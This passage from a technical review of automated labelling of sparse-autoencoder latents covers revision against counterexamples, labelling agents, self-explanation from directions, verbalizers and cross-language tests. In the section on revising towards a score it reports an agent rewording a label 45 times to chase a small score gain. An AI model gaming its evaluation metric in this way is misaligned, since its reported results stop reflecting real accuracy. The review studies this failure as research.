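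Several labels also take more work to produce and read. PRISM shows the explainer up to 100 excerpts of 512 tokens for each unit. That is up to 51,200 tokens, about 40 times as much text as the 40 short passages that Paulo and colleagues use. Merging similar labels afterwards would reduce the repetition, but someone would have to decide how similar two labels must be to be merged. A loose threshold could merge "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" into "bridge", and a strict one could leave five labels for time.

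## Revising a label against counterexamples

An explainer that writes a label in one pass has no chance to correct it. Other methods test the label on further texts and have the explainer revise it. The loop has four steps:

1. The explainer writes one or more labels from activating examples.
2. A language model writes texts, or searches a corpus for them. Some should activate the unit if the label is right, and others should not.
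3. The subject model reads the texts, and the researchers' program records the unit's activations.
4. The explainer keeps the label, drops it or changes it. A changed label goes back to step 2.

The label needs narrowing if it covers a text on which the unit is inactive, and widening if the unit is active on a text the label doesn't cover.

*SAGE* follows these steps with GPT-5 in every role. It starts from the ten passages with the strongest activations and four competing labels. After each test, GPT-5 accepts the label, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. The last option is useful because a model can write an unsuitable text for a correct label, so one text that produces no activation doesn't refute the label.

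### A narrower label and a wider one

Neuronpedia's label for one unit of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, covered English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* tested texts containing "won't" and "don't", and the unit didn't activate on either. The revised label covers only "can't". The revision raised precision by excluding text on which the unit is inactive. Recall stayed the same only if the unit is also inactive on other contractions, such as "isn't" and "couldn't", which the two tests didn't cover.

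A round of revision can also widen a label. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne studied a latent that Delphi labelled "The phrase 'so far'", while human experts wrote a label that also includes "thus far" and "to date". To get from the first label to the second, a round could test the sentence "Nobody has claimed the prize to date". Delphi's label doesn't cover this sentence, so if the latent is active on it, the label needs to be wider.

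Counterexamples that widen a label are harder to find than those that narrow one. To check whether a label is too general, a model only has to write texts that fit it and see whether the unit activates. Widening a label requires texts that activate the unit but don't fit the label, and the label gives little indication of what those might be. The search therefore has to include recorded passages, especially those with weak activations, or guesses at related phrases.

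This may be why revision improved some of *SAGE*'s results more than others. *SAGE* compared its labels with Neuronpedia's on ten units in each of 12 layers, four layers from each of three models. In one test, a language model wrote sentences from each label, and the score was the share of sentences that reached at least half the strongest activation in the original examples. Averaged over the layers, this share was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.59 for *SAGE*'s. The simulation score on held-out passages differed less, at 0.64 for Neuronpedia and 0.71 for *SAGE*. The larger gain on the first test is unsurprising, because that test mainly measures precision and resembles the tests used during revision.

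Revision can also fill a label with exceptions. One of the finished labels names "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", then excludes plurals, unrelated cities ending in "-stadt" and similar spellings such as "hamster". The exclusions make it clear that "Armstrongs" should not activate the unit, but they also make the label harder to understand.

### Finding texts that refute a label

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and fail to account for polysemanticity. They use similarity to find close negatives, which refute such labels better than random text does. They also write structured labels made of components and revise them through a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improve the labels, and that their negatives reveal biases in existing methods.

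In principle, dividing a label into components makes it easier to revise, because the explainer can change the condition that a counterexample contradicts and keep the others. If the "stop" latent turned out to be active after "can't" as well, the explainer would only need to add "can't" to the list of words that can come before "stop". With a tree of revisions instead of a single chain, the search can also return to an earlier version when a change makes the label worse.

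Some counterexamples show that a label should be replaced, not broadened or narrowed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes latents that seem to represent reasoning, and variants of their most strongly activating examples that suppress them. If a variant suppresses the latent but preserves the reasoning, "reasoning" is the wrong label. The paper concludes that such latents can track simpler patterns that often occur with reasoning.

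### An agent with testing tools

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix the faults they had found in Delphi's labels for Gemma 2 2B. They required each label to account for most of the latent's activity, be at most two short sentences long, fit edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect the latent had on the model's output. Besides the seven labels they rejected as too broad, seven described the input when the latent was better described by its output. Two were wrong, including one that labeled tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings". Three were unclear or too long, one of which used 89 words for a pattern the researchers described in 14.

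The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could look up examples at different activation strengths, find inactive passages, steer the model and score its own labels. Its most useful tool tested a label in four ways:

- with texts that should activate the latent
- with texts that should not
- with pairs of texts that differ only in the element the label names
- with texts designed to break the label.

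For one latent, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" alone would activate it. It didn't, because the latent responds to recorded evidence. For another, the agent found that the latent also responds to paragraph breaks, which Delphi's label did not cover.

These improvements did not carry over to the average scores. The table compares the three sets of labels for 27 latents.

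| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents with the best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 latents, so the sample gives little reason to prefer either one's labels. But Delphi costs less. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, which would come to roughly $6,000 to $28,000 for all the latents in this SAE.

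*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a more successful agent, which tests competing labels with targeted prompts, and reports that it improves on one-pass labels for Gemma 2 models. The paper combines several measures to evaluate labels, so the two results may differ because of how labels were scored as well as because of the agents.

### Why the experts' labels scored badly

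The experts were interpretability researchers who could test their own prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. They wrote their labels to meet all five criteria, but the labels scored 16 points below Delphi's on average. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in the experts' labels led the scorer to make errors, and that some latents have no clean description. Some of the experts' labels may also have been wrong.

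The "so far" latent is good evidence of a scoring problem. Delphi's short label scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' fuller label scored 59%. If half the test passages activated the latent, as is usual, the scorer using the short label must have accepted at least 95% of those passages. The fuller label also covers every passage containing "so far", so a scorer that applied it correctly would have accepted about as many or more. The fuller label could have lost points on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", but these phrases are far too rare in random text to explain the 38.5-point drop.

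The scorer may have been misled by the wording of the experts' label, which says which word activates the latent within each phrase (such as "to" in "to date"), whereas in detection the scorer judges whole passages. But the experts' label may not have been much more accurate than Delphi's. If the scorer accepted 95% of the activating passages because they contained "so far", the other two phrases can't account for many of those passages.

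A confused scorer doesn't explain every low score so easily. The experts described another latent as active on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this label scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Random guessing would score about 50%, and almost never as low as 30.5% on a test of 200 passages. The scorer therefore seems to have applied a rule that was negatively correlated with the latent's activity. It may have used a different definition of "nonstandard" than the experts did, or the label may have been wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the label accurate when they tested it by hand, but people who write tests for a label can miss the same cases as the people who wrote it.

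The experts labeled a third latent as anticipating a next token related to applications. Their label scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection measures how well a label identifies the passages that activate a latent, so it isn't a fair test of a label about what the model will write next.

To see whether some latents are harder to describe, the researchers grouped them by the share of each latent's total activation that falls on its most common token. A low share means the activation is spread over many tokens. The table gives average scores.

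| Share on the most common token | Latents | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Less than 10% | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Scores were generally lower for latents with more widely spread activity, which supports the idea that some latents are harder to describe. But the experts scored 11 to 20 points lower than Delphi in every group, including the one with the simplest latents. Differences in difficulty between latents can't explain that gap, because both labelled the same latents.

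The embedding scores suggest that the experts usually identified the right subject matter, since their average was only 1.6 points below Delphi's. But this test compares meanings and doesn't require a scorer to apply a label's conditions, so it would probably miss a condition that was wrong.

The scorer probably accounts for much of the experts' disadvantage, but we can't tell from this study how much. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both sets of automatic labels and graded all three sets, so labels in its own style may have been easier for it to apply. The sample is also small, and every latent comes from one SAE on one layer. Rescoring the same labels with a stronger model, or with people who had not written them, would help show whether the gap came from the scorer or the labels. If the experts' labels then did much better, that would suggest the original scorer was the cause.

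### Revising towards a score

An agent that sees its own scores can improve them without making the label more accurate. For the latent with the grammatical words, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories over five rounds. It then reworded its label 45 times in a row to try to get a 2% improvement, without running any more tests.

Chance alone could produce an improvement of that size. If rewording a label never changed its accuracy but moved its score at random, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 45 versions would still score about 2.2 points above the average. If that random variation came from the particular test passages, the gain would disappear on new ones.

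A gain that comes from the scorer's biases is harder to detect, because it would persist on new passages. Suppose an agent revised the experts' label for the "so far" latent by removing "thus far" and "to date" and simplifying the wording. The label's detection score would rise from 59% to 97.5%. After a few such cases, the labels and scores in the agent's prompt would suggest that adding conditions lowers the score, and the agent might stop looking for them. Only a different scorer or a human reader could show that the deleted conditions were correct.

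Researchers can also steer an agent towards labels that suit the scorer when they edit its instructions. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that their agent's labels became more like Delphi's as they revised its prompt, because that style scored higher. The agent also rarely used its steering tool, since learning how a latent affects the model's output didn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result scored better than both Delphi and the agent. The researchers concluded that every approach they tried was moving towards gaming the scores.

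In several runs, the agent found a correct label partway through, but kept revising and replaced it with a worse one. Its runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and it tended to give recent findings more weight than earlier ones. Letting it save notes and reread them before writing the final label helped.

*NeuronScope* revises labels using only their scores, without counterexamples. GPT-4o describes the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and splits the description into single conditions. The method groups similar conditions and takes one label from each group. GPT-4o then writes eight new versions of each label per round, for up to five rounds, and the method keeps the version with the highest simulation score. The revision prompt lists the earlier labels and their scores but none of the passages where those labels failed.

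Average scores were about 0.05 to 0.10 higher after revision in all 12 layers tested, with 200 neurons per layer. In a separate check on 20 neurons, the scores levelled off after about five rounds. The comparison is with the labels before revision, so it doesn't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of choosing among up to 40 candidates. Some of the gain may also be luck if the final scores come from the same passages used to choose among the candidates.

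Higher scores did not guarantee labels of the right breadth. An older method described one Llama neuron as active on the names of certain American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. *NeuronScope* gave the same neuron three labels. One covers only the word "Rolla", another covers towns known for particular institutions, and the last covers the names of towns and cities "worldwide, irrespective of context, language, or script". The last label includes everything the other two cover and is probably far too general. Because the method works from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, it may never have tested the label on the thousands of towns that leave the neuron inactive.

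### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses the score to train the explainer. The explainer reads the latent's direction instead of example passages. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then writes six candidate labels for each latent. Another model writes four texts for each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of them produces.

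The researchers pair the best candidate label with one that scored at least 15% lower, if there is one. They then use direct preference optimisation to train the explainer to make the better label more likely and the worse one less likely. The improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round.

This score is high if even one of the label's four texts activates the latent strongly, and it doesn't measure how much of the latent's other activating text the label covers. For the invented latent that is most active on cooking but more often active on chemistry, "cooking" would score at least as well as "cooking or chemistry". The training therefore does little to make the explainer mention weaker uses.

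In the paper's examples, the labels become narrower. Each percentage is the share of ten newly written texts that activated the latent to at least half its recorded maximum.

| Stage | Label for a latent about ships | Texts that worked | Label for a latent about web code | Texts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Naval ships and their specifications | 0% | HTML tags and their attributes | 0% |
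| After round 1 | Shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 80% | The opening tag for a table footnote | 0% |
| After round 2 | Shipbuilding and commissioning, especially of Royal Navy ships | 100% | Opening and closing superscript tags | 100% |

Both final labels are clearly better than the first ones at producing activating text. Whether "Royal Navy" belongs in the ship label is less certain, because texts about British ships can't show whether the latent is also active on American ones.

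In *SAEExplainer*, raising the number of candidates per latent from two to ten made the written texts activate the latents more reliably, but made the labels worse at describing the latents' effect on the model's output. The paper suggests that selecting labels for high activation narrows their meaning. Different scores can therefore give an explainer different faults. Parkhamchuk and Payne's scorer seemed to push labels towards simple wording, while *SAEExplainer*'s favours labels that describe the strongest activations.

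However, the training did more than exploit the score. In a human test, three people each read labels for 50 latents and, for each latent, chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. They chose correctly for 43.7 latents on average with *SAEExplainer*'s labels, compared with 31 for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40.7 for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 25. These people took no part in the training, so their results are good evidence that the labels had become better at excluding similar text.

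It is weaker evidence about recall, because the activating text in every pair was a strong example. A label that described only what activates the latent most strongly could be enough to identify the activating text in every pair. To find out whether the training made labels too specific, the researchers would need to repeat the test with weakly activating passages.

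## Labelling a direction without showing examples

*SAEExplainer* can label a latent from its direction alone because a direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations a model passes between layers. Researchers can therefore put the direction into a language model's activations in place of a word and ask the model what the word means.

### Asking the model what X means

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried this on latents of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, without training it for the task. They call the method self-explanation because the subject model is also the explainer. It has four steps:

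1. Write the question "What is the meaning of the word X?", where X is a placeholder token.
2. While the model reads the question, replace its activations at X in an early layer with *s* × *d*, where *d* is the latent's decoder direction and *s* is a number called the scale.
3. Start the model's answer with "The meaning of the word X is".
4. Let the model finish the sentence, which gives the label.

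The label depends heavily on the scale, *s*. When *s* is too low, the model's answers contradict one another, probably because the signal is too weak for it to use. When *s* is too high, the model gives generic answers such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". That label is far too general because it fits almost any latent.

The best scale differs between latents. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore generated answers at 32 scales from 0 to 200 and looked for a way to choose among them automatically. They first measured self-similarity, which is how closely the model's activations at the end of the prompt, in layer 16, point in the latent's direction. This detects scales that are too low, but it keeps rising after the answers have become generic. They also measured entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. Entropy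 often dips near the best scale and rises when the answers become generic, but its lowest value is usually at a scale that is too low. Combining the two worked better than either alone:

composite(*s*) = α × self-similarity(*s*) − (1 − α) × entropy(*s*)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and both measures are first put on a common range.

Choosing the scale this way left fewer answers to read but barely improved agreement with existing labels. Llama 70B judged that the answers matched Neuronpedia's labels for about 51% of latents when it had all 32, and for about 54% when it had only the three with the highest composite.

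Kharlapenko and colleagues then inspected 100 latents for which Llama had found no match. They judged each one twice, first accepting answers that conveyed the general meaning and then applying a stricter standard.

| Result | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only Neuronpedia correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right answer outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
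| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Latent hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Under the strict standard, self-explanation only ties with Neuronpedia's labels, largely because its answers tend to be too general. For example, one latent activates strongly only on "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, while self-explanation gave its broader meaning. Even the tie makes self-explanation look better than it is, because GPT-3.5 wrote Neuronpedia's labels from only a few of the strongest examples.

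Asking for a meaning also works poorly for some latents. For a latent that is active on words beginning with "Char", the answers included definitions of a gift, apparently from "charity", and of something charming. When the researchers instead told the model to repeat X four times, its output was closer to the letters themselves. The prompt can therefore determine whether the label describes a meaning or a spelling.

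### What a direction leaves out

Kharlapenko and colleagues see it as an advantage that a direction covers the latent's full range of activations at once. It does avoid the bias that comes from showing only the strongest passages. But a direction doesn't fully determine when a latent is active. For a typical SAE, the activation is

*f* = max(0, *v* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the model's list of activations, *v* is the latent's encoder direction, and *b* is a constant. The product *v* · *h* measures how far the activations point in that direction, and *b* sets how large it must be before the latent activates.

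Suppose *v* · *h* is 10 for "compile", 4 for "assemble" and 3 for "gather". The latent is active only on "compile" if *b* = −8, but on all three words if *b* = −2. The direction is the same in both cases, so a model that receives only the direction can't tell whether the label should cover just "compile" or all three words.

Self-explanation uses the decoder direction, which leaves out even more. It describes what the latent adds when the SAE reconstructs the activations, not what makes the latent activate. The Gemma latent for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "short" because of absorption, but its decoder direction need not reflect that exception.

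De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, found some evidence that this limits what a model can learn from a direction. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that activate any direction it receives, and tested it on 512 latents it had not seen in training. For 6.5% of these latents, none of the 64 texts it wrote activated the latent. The failures were concentrated among rare latents and those that depend on position. It failed on 29% of latents for lists and tables, but 0.1% of latents for topics.

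A language model that had read activating passages could write texts that worked, so poor writing doesn't fully explain the failures. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction sometimes doesn't specify the context in which the latent activates. If so, even a better-trained explainer would still need some examples.

### Training an explainer on directions

Training does help with most latents. *SAEVerbalizer* fine-tunes Gemma 3 models to turn decoder directions into labels. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the method adds the direction to the activations at the prompt's last four tokens:

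*h*′ = *h* + α × *n* × *d*/‖*d*‖

Dividing *d* by its length ‖*d*‖ gives every direction a length of 1, and *n* is the average length of the activations at those four tokens. The default scale α is 0.2. The explainer writes at most 15 tokens, and training changes only the layers after the one that receives the direction.

The training labels come from Neuronpedia. The researchers first hand-checked 200 random latents from one Gemma 3 27B SAE. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label.

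Another language model, Qwen3-30B, therefore filtered the labels in two rounds. It read each label alongside some of the examples that activated the latent most strongly, rated how consistent the examples were and how specific the label was, and counted how many examples the label matched. A label qualified for training if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings and matched at least seven of eight examples. The first-round instructions cap the specificity rating of vague labels, such as "sentence endings", at 2.

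This filter should remove the vaguest labels. But it uses only strongly activating passages, so it could still accept labels that are too specific or somewhat too general, such as "the word *stop*" for the invented latent.

The table shows how often the best version of *SAEVerbalizer*, built on Gemma 3 27B, gave unseen latents labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's, as a percentage of those latents. The ordinary test latents met the same standard as the training labels, while the strict test latents scored 5 on both ratings. The SAE's training gives priority to low-numbered latents.

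| Training labels | Ordinary | Strict | Strict and low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Without training, the model's labels almost never matched Neuronpedia's, so the ability to label latents comes mostly from the training labels. Model size also matters, as the best version built on the 1B model, trained on 12,000 labels, matched Neuronpedia on only 19.6% of ordinary test latents. Results would probably be worse for an average latent, because all the test latents had passed the filter.

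Agreement between two labels reveals little about their breadth, because the judge is instructed to count them as agreeing if one is a special case of the other, or even if they are strongly associated. For example, "the word *stop*" would agree with "*stop* after *won't*".

### Whether the explainer inherits the breadth of its training labels

*SAEVerbalizer* acknowledges that its labels may inherit errors from Neuronpedia's. But it doesn't simply copy their breadth, as these selected examples show.

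| Neuronpedia's label | *SAEVerbalizer*'s label | Most active token in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever | "forever" |
| describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty | "nasty" |
| energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere | "lively", including in debates and music |
| utmost care, respect, or seriousness | utmost importance | "utmost", before various nouns |

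The first two labels are narrower than Neuronpedia's and fit the examples better. The other two are probably too specific, because they add a noun that the latent doesn't seem to require.

An explainer trained on thousands of labels may not reproduce errors found in only a few of them, but it is likely to reproduce errors they share. If Neuronpedia's labels usually describe the strongest activations and omit weaker ones, the trained explainer will probably do the same. Scoring both sets of labels on the same passages, including weak activations and close negatives, would test this, but the paper measures only how well the two sets agree.

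Training seems to solve the problem of scale. For values of α from 0.1 to 1, agreement on ordinary test latents stayed between 50.6% and 53.6%, and dropped to 18.9% only at 0.01. However, the researchers trained a separate version for each value, so these results don't show what happens when the scale changes after training.

The wording of the prompt had little effect either, with agreement ranging from 52.2% to 53.7% across five versions. The version that added "Answer with a specific label" scored 52.2%, and the default scored 52.3%. That instruction may still have made the labels more specific, since the judge would often count a narrower label as agreeing.

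### Describing a whole activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained explainers without labels for latents. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives the subject model's activations at one token and describes them in words. The second tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. Before this stage, both models learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, so their outputs still reflect learned habits.

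This method describes everything the activations represent at one token, such as the language, genre and topic of the text and what might come next. In an SAE, dozens of latents combine to represent all of this, but a label has to describe the contribution of only one.

*SAEVerbalizer* gives a small example of how combining directions can hide their separate meanings. When the researchers inserted two directions at once, labelled "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the explainer produced "love of coffee". This describes the pair sensibly but would be too specific as a label for either latent.

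A verbalizer can label a latent from its direction instead of a full set of activations. Neuronpedia offers an experimental version of this. The verbalizer has learned from full activations, so a single direction is an unfamiliar input, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that it can still identify a direction's subject. They built 334 directions from texts about known concepts and had a language model choose each concept from ten candidates. The model chose correctly for 92.8% of the directions when it read a verbalizer's descriptions, and for 61.4% when it read the corpus passages that best matched the direction. This test doesn't show whether a label is too general or too specific, because the model only needs the right subject to choose correctly.

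On real latents, labels written from corpus passages scored highest on detection and fuzzing. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one set of labels for the 512 latents from these passages, another from a verbalizer's descriptions, and a third from texts generated by De Schamphelaere and colleagues' system. The second and third sets scored about the same.

The labels from generated texts were too specific. With them, the scorer accepted only 38% of activating passages, compared with 71% for labels from corpus passages, although it was better at rejecting inactive ones. The generated texts were less varied than the corpus passages, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this is because training rewarded only how well each text matched the direction. Choosing a more varied set of generated texts did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of label.

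### Labels from several descriptions

Another way to use a verbalizer is to describe the full activations at several points where a latent is active, then look for what the descriptions have in common. In an experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, the author tried this on 40 latents of Gemma 3 27B. For each latent, the author took the five passages that activated it most strongly, cut each one off at the token where the latent was most active, and had the verbalizer describe the activations there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a label from the five descriptions. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels from the passages themselves.

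Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for both kinds of label. On an embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer in meaning to the inactive passages than to the activating ones. The author concluded that the method was a terrible way to produce labels, but also suspected that the tests were flawed, and suggested keeping the descriptions to help people label the hardest latents.

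The latents may explain much of this result. *SAEVerbalizer* checked latents in another layer of the same model and found no coherent pattern for 77.5% of them. If that held here, about 31 of the 40 latents would have no good label. If labels for those 31 averaged 0.5 and labels for the other nine averaged 0.8, the overall average would be only about 0.57.

The labels from descriptions also tended to be very general, such as "incomplete syntactic structures" and "truncated phrases requiring completion". These fit any passage that stops in the middle of a sentence, and the experiment had cut every passage short. The summaries used in the verbalizer's early training also had to say what the end of the text implied. The shared theme that Claude found may therefore have come partly from the method, not the latent. Describing activations from similar passages on which the latent is inactive would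 help separate the method's effect from the latent's.

### Cost and the risk of invention

Labelling a direction takes little compute once the explainer exists. Self-explanation needs no training but generates 32 answers per latent to find a good scale. The largest *SAEVerbalizer* models took about two hours to train on four A100 processors, or eight processor-hours, and write at most 15 tokens per label. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, for its main training stage, and writes about 500 tokens per description.

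Labelling a direction without examples saves little money, because the label still has to be scored, which requires recorded activations. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, scoring labels by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing them from examples. *SAEVerbalizer* also needs example-based labels for training.

A model is probably more likely to invent plausible details when it labels a direction without seeing examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers often make false claims about the text behind an activation, though claims about its theme are more reliable than claims about specific details. In one case, a verbalizer correctly identified the subject as Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe a verbalizer's output for a single direction built to represent calls to action. The verbalizer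 recognised promotional writing but added references to Dostoevsky and cryptocurrency. A label that included those details would be far too specific.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens, and can check claims about the text against the text. Neither check is possible for a direction, because it has no neighbouring tokens or source text. Generating several descriptions of the same direction could show which details vary, but it would not reveal an error that the verbalizer makes every time.

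Specific questions can make invented answers harder to spot, because they hint at what a plausible answer would look like, while a fixed request for a description does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer researchers' questions about activations, and simple wording changes shifted their test scores by up to 10% either way. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, the model invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

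De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid part of the problem by generating texts instead of descriptions, because running a text through the subject model shows whether it activates the direction. An explainer still has to write the label and decide how far to generalise from the text.

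## Whether labels hold on new text, in other languages and for the model's output

An explainer reads a few dozen passages at most, but people apply its label to anything the subject model might read or write. Most scoring methods test the label on more passages from the same corpus, but an auditor needs it to hold on new text, perhaps in another language. Someone who uses the label to steer the model needs it to predict what the model will write.

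### New text that resembles the examples

A label that describes a latent's examples perfectly can still fail on new text of the same kind, because the latent may be inactive there. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a latent's sensitivity as the share of texts similar to its examples that activate it. This is closer to the precision of an ideal label than to a label's recall, which other papers call sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.6, a label that covered exactly the kind of text in the examples would still be too general, because the latent would be inactive on 40% of that text.

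The method uses no labels, so a faulty label can't affect the result. It has three steps:

1. Run two million tokens of text through the subject model and collect 15 examples of 21 tokens for each latent, mixing strong and weaker activations as SAEBench does.
2. Show GPT-4.1 mini the examples with the active tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples share and vary in the same ways that they do.
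3. Run ten of the new texts through the subject model and count how many activate the latent.

For a latent that is active on "watermelon", for instance, the new texts might mention one in a sorbet recipe or an eating competition.

On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline in sensitivity remained after Tian and colleagues corrected for how often the latents are active. Wider SAEs also had lower sensitivity in each of the seven SAE types they tested from another collection.

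Puri and colleagues found that labels score lower on clarity in a wider SAE, and suggested that labels become too general as latents become more specific. But sensitivity, which doesn't depend on labels, also falls in wider SAEs, so some of the drop in clarity may come from the latents themselves. This is probably the smaller part, because clarity fell by 0.14 when the number of latents quadrupled, while sensitivity fell by only about 0.07 when the number rose sixteenfold. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though.

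In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic label to GPT-4.1 mini's prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After looking at samples, Tian and colleagues attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise. The comparison could also help diagnose problems with individual latents. If texts written from the examples activate a latent but texts written from its label don't, the label is probably at fault. If neither does, the latent may have gaps, like the latent for words beginning with S that is inactive on "short".

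Even when labels hold up well on average, some fail on many new texts. In one SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the 2,061 tested had labels that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test. For 82 of these, at least half the new texts failed to activate the latent, and for 23 of those 82, at least 80% failed. A label can still score 0.9 because SAEBench chooses its inactive passages at random.

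To check that the new texts were similar to a latent's examples, people compared them without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the latent, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the passages that did activate it as indistinguishable. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 mini had followed the pattern people see in the examples. The latent may have gaps in its response to that pattern, or it may consistently follow a rule based on something people don't see. In either case, a label that describes the visible pattern would be too general.

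A few of the failures may come from the way GPT-4.1 mini wrote the texts. In about 30% of the texts, five or fewer tokens came before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and these texts more often failed to activate it. Eight latents had a label score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that short openings explain three of these cases.

The results also describe an easier group of latents than most users will encounter. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that were inactive on more than 10% of their own examples after the examples were cut to 21 tokens. This removed 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. In the other collection, the same filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Many of the excluded latents probably need more than 21 tokens of context, so their low sensitivity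 isn't necessarily a fault. But a label written from the same short examples would still be too general.

### The same sentence in another language

A label such as "political leaders" doesn't mention a language, so readers will assume it applies to all languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The two versions of a Serbian sentence therefore have the same words and meaning.

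The sentences came from a collection of professional translations and covered news, travel and general knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated it into the other languages. Native speakers checked and corrected the results.

Karne first looked for latents that seem to respond to meaning. For each sentence, these were the latents active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, alphabet and wording. Karne then looked up each latent's label on Neuronpedia and kept the latent only if a language model judged that the label described content rather than, for example, an alphabet or a grammatical form. Finally, Karne tested whether the remaining latents were also active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often they were inactive.

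| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin alphabet | Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One latent in layer 53 has the label "political leaders". It was active on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label covers all four versions, so it is broader than the text that activates the latent.

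The gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound, because Karne tested only latents that were active on the sentence in both English and Russian, and did not use either Serbian version to select them. If Karne had instead chosen latents that were active on the Serbian versions, English would presumably have looked worse.

The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem. In layer 16, latents were inactive about equally often in both alphabets. In layer 53, they were inactive 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Meaning can't explain the difference. Cyrillic text splits into more tokens (45 per sentence on average, compared with about 40), but in a related test the difference in token counts explained only 3% of the variation in how many latents the two versions shared.

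The percentages are hard to apply to an audit, partly because Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence. A latent labelled "airport" could be active on the Serbian word for airport in the middle of a sentence and inactive by the end, and this would count as a failure. An auditor who looked at every token might find fewer failures.

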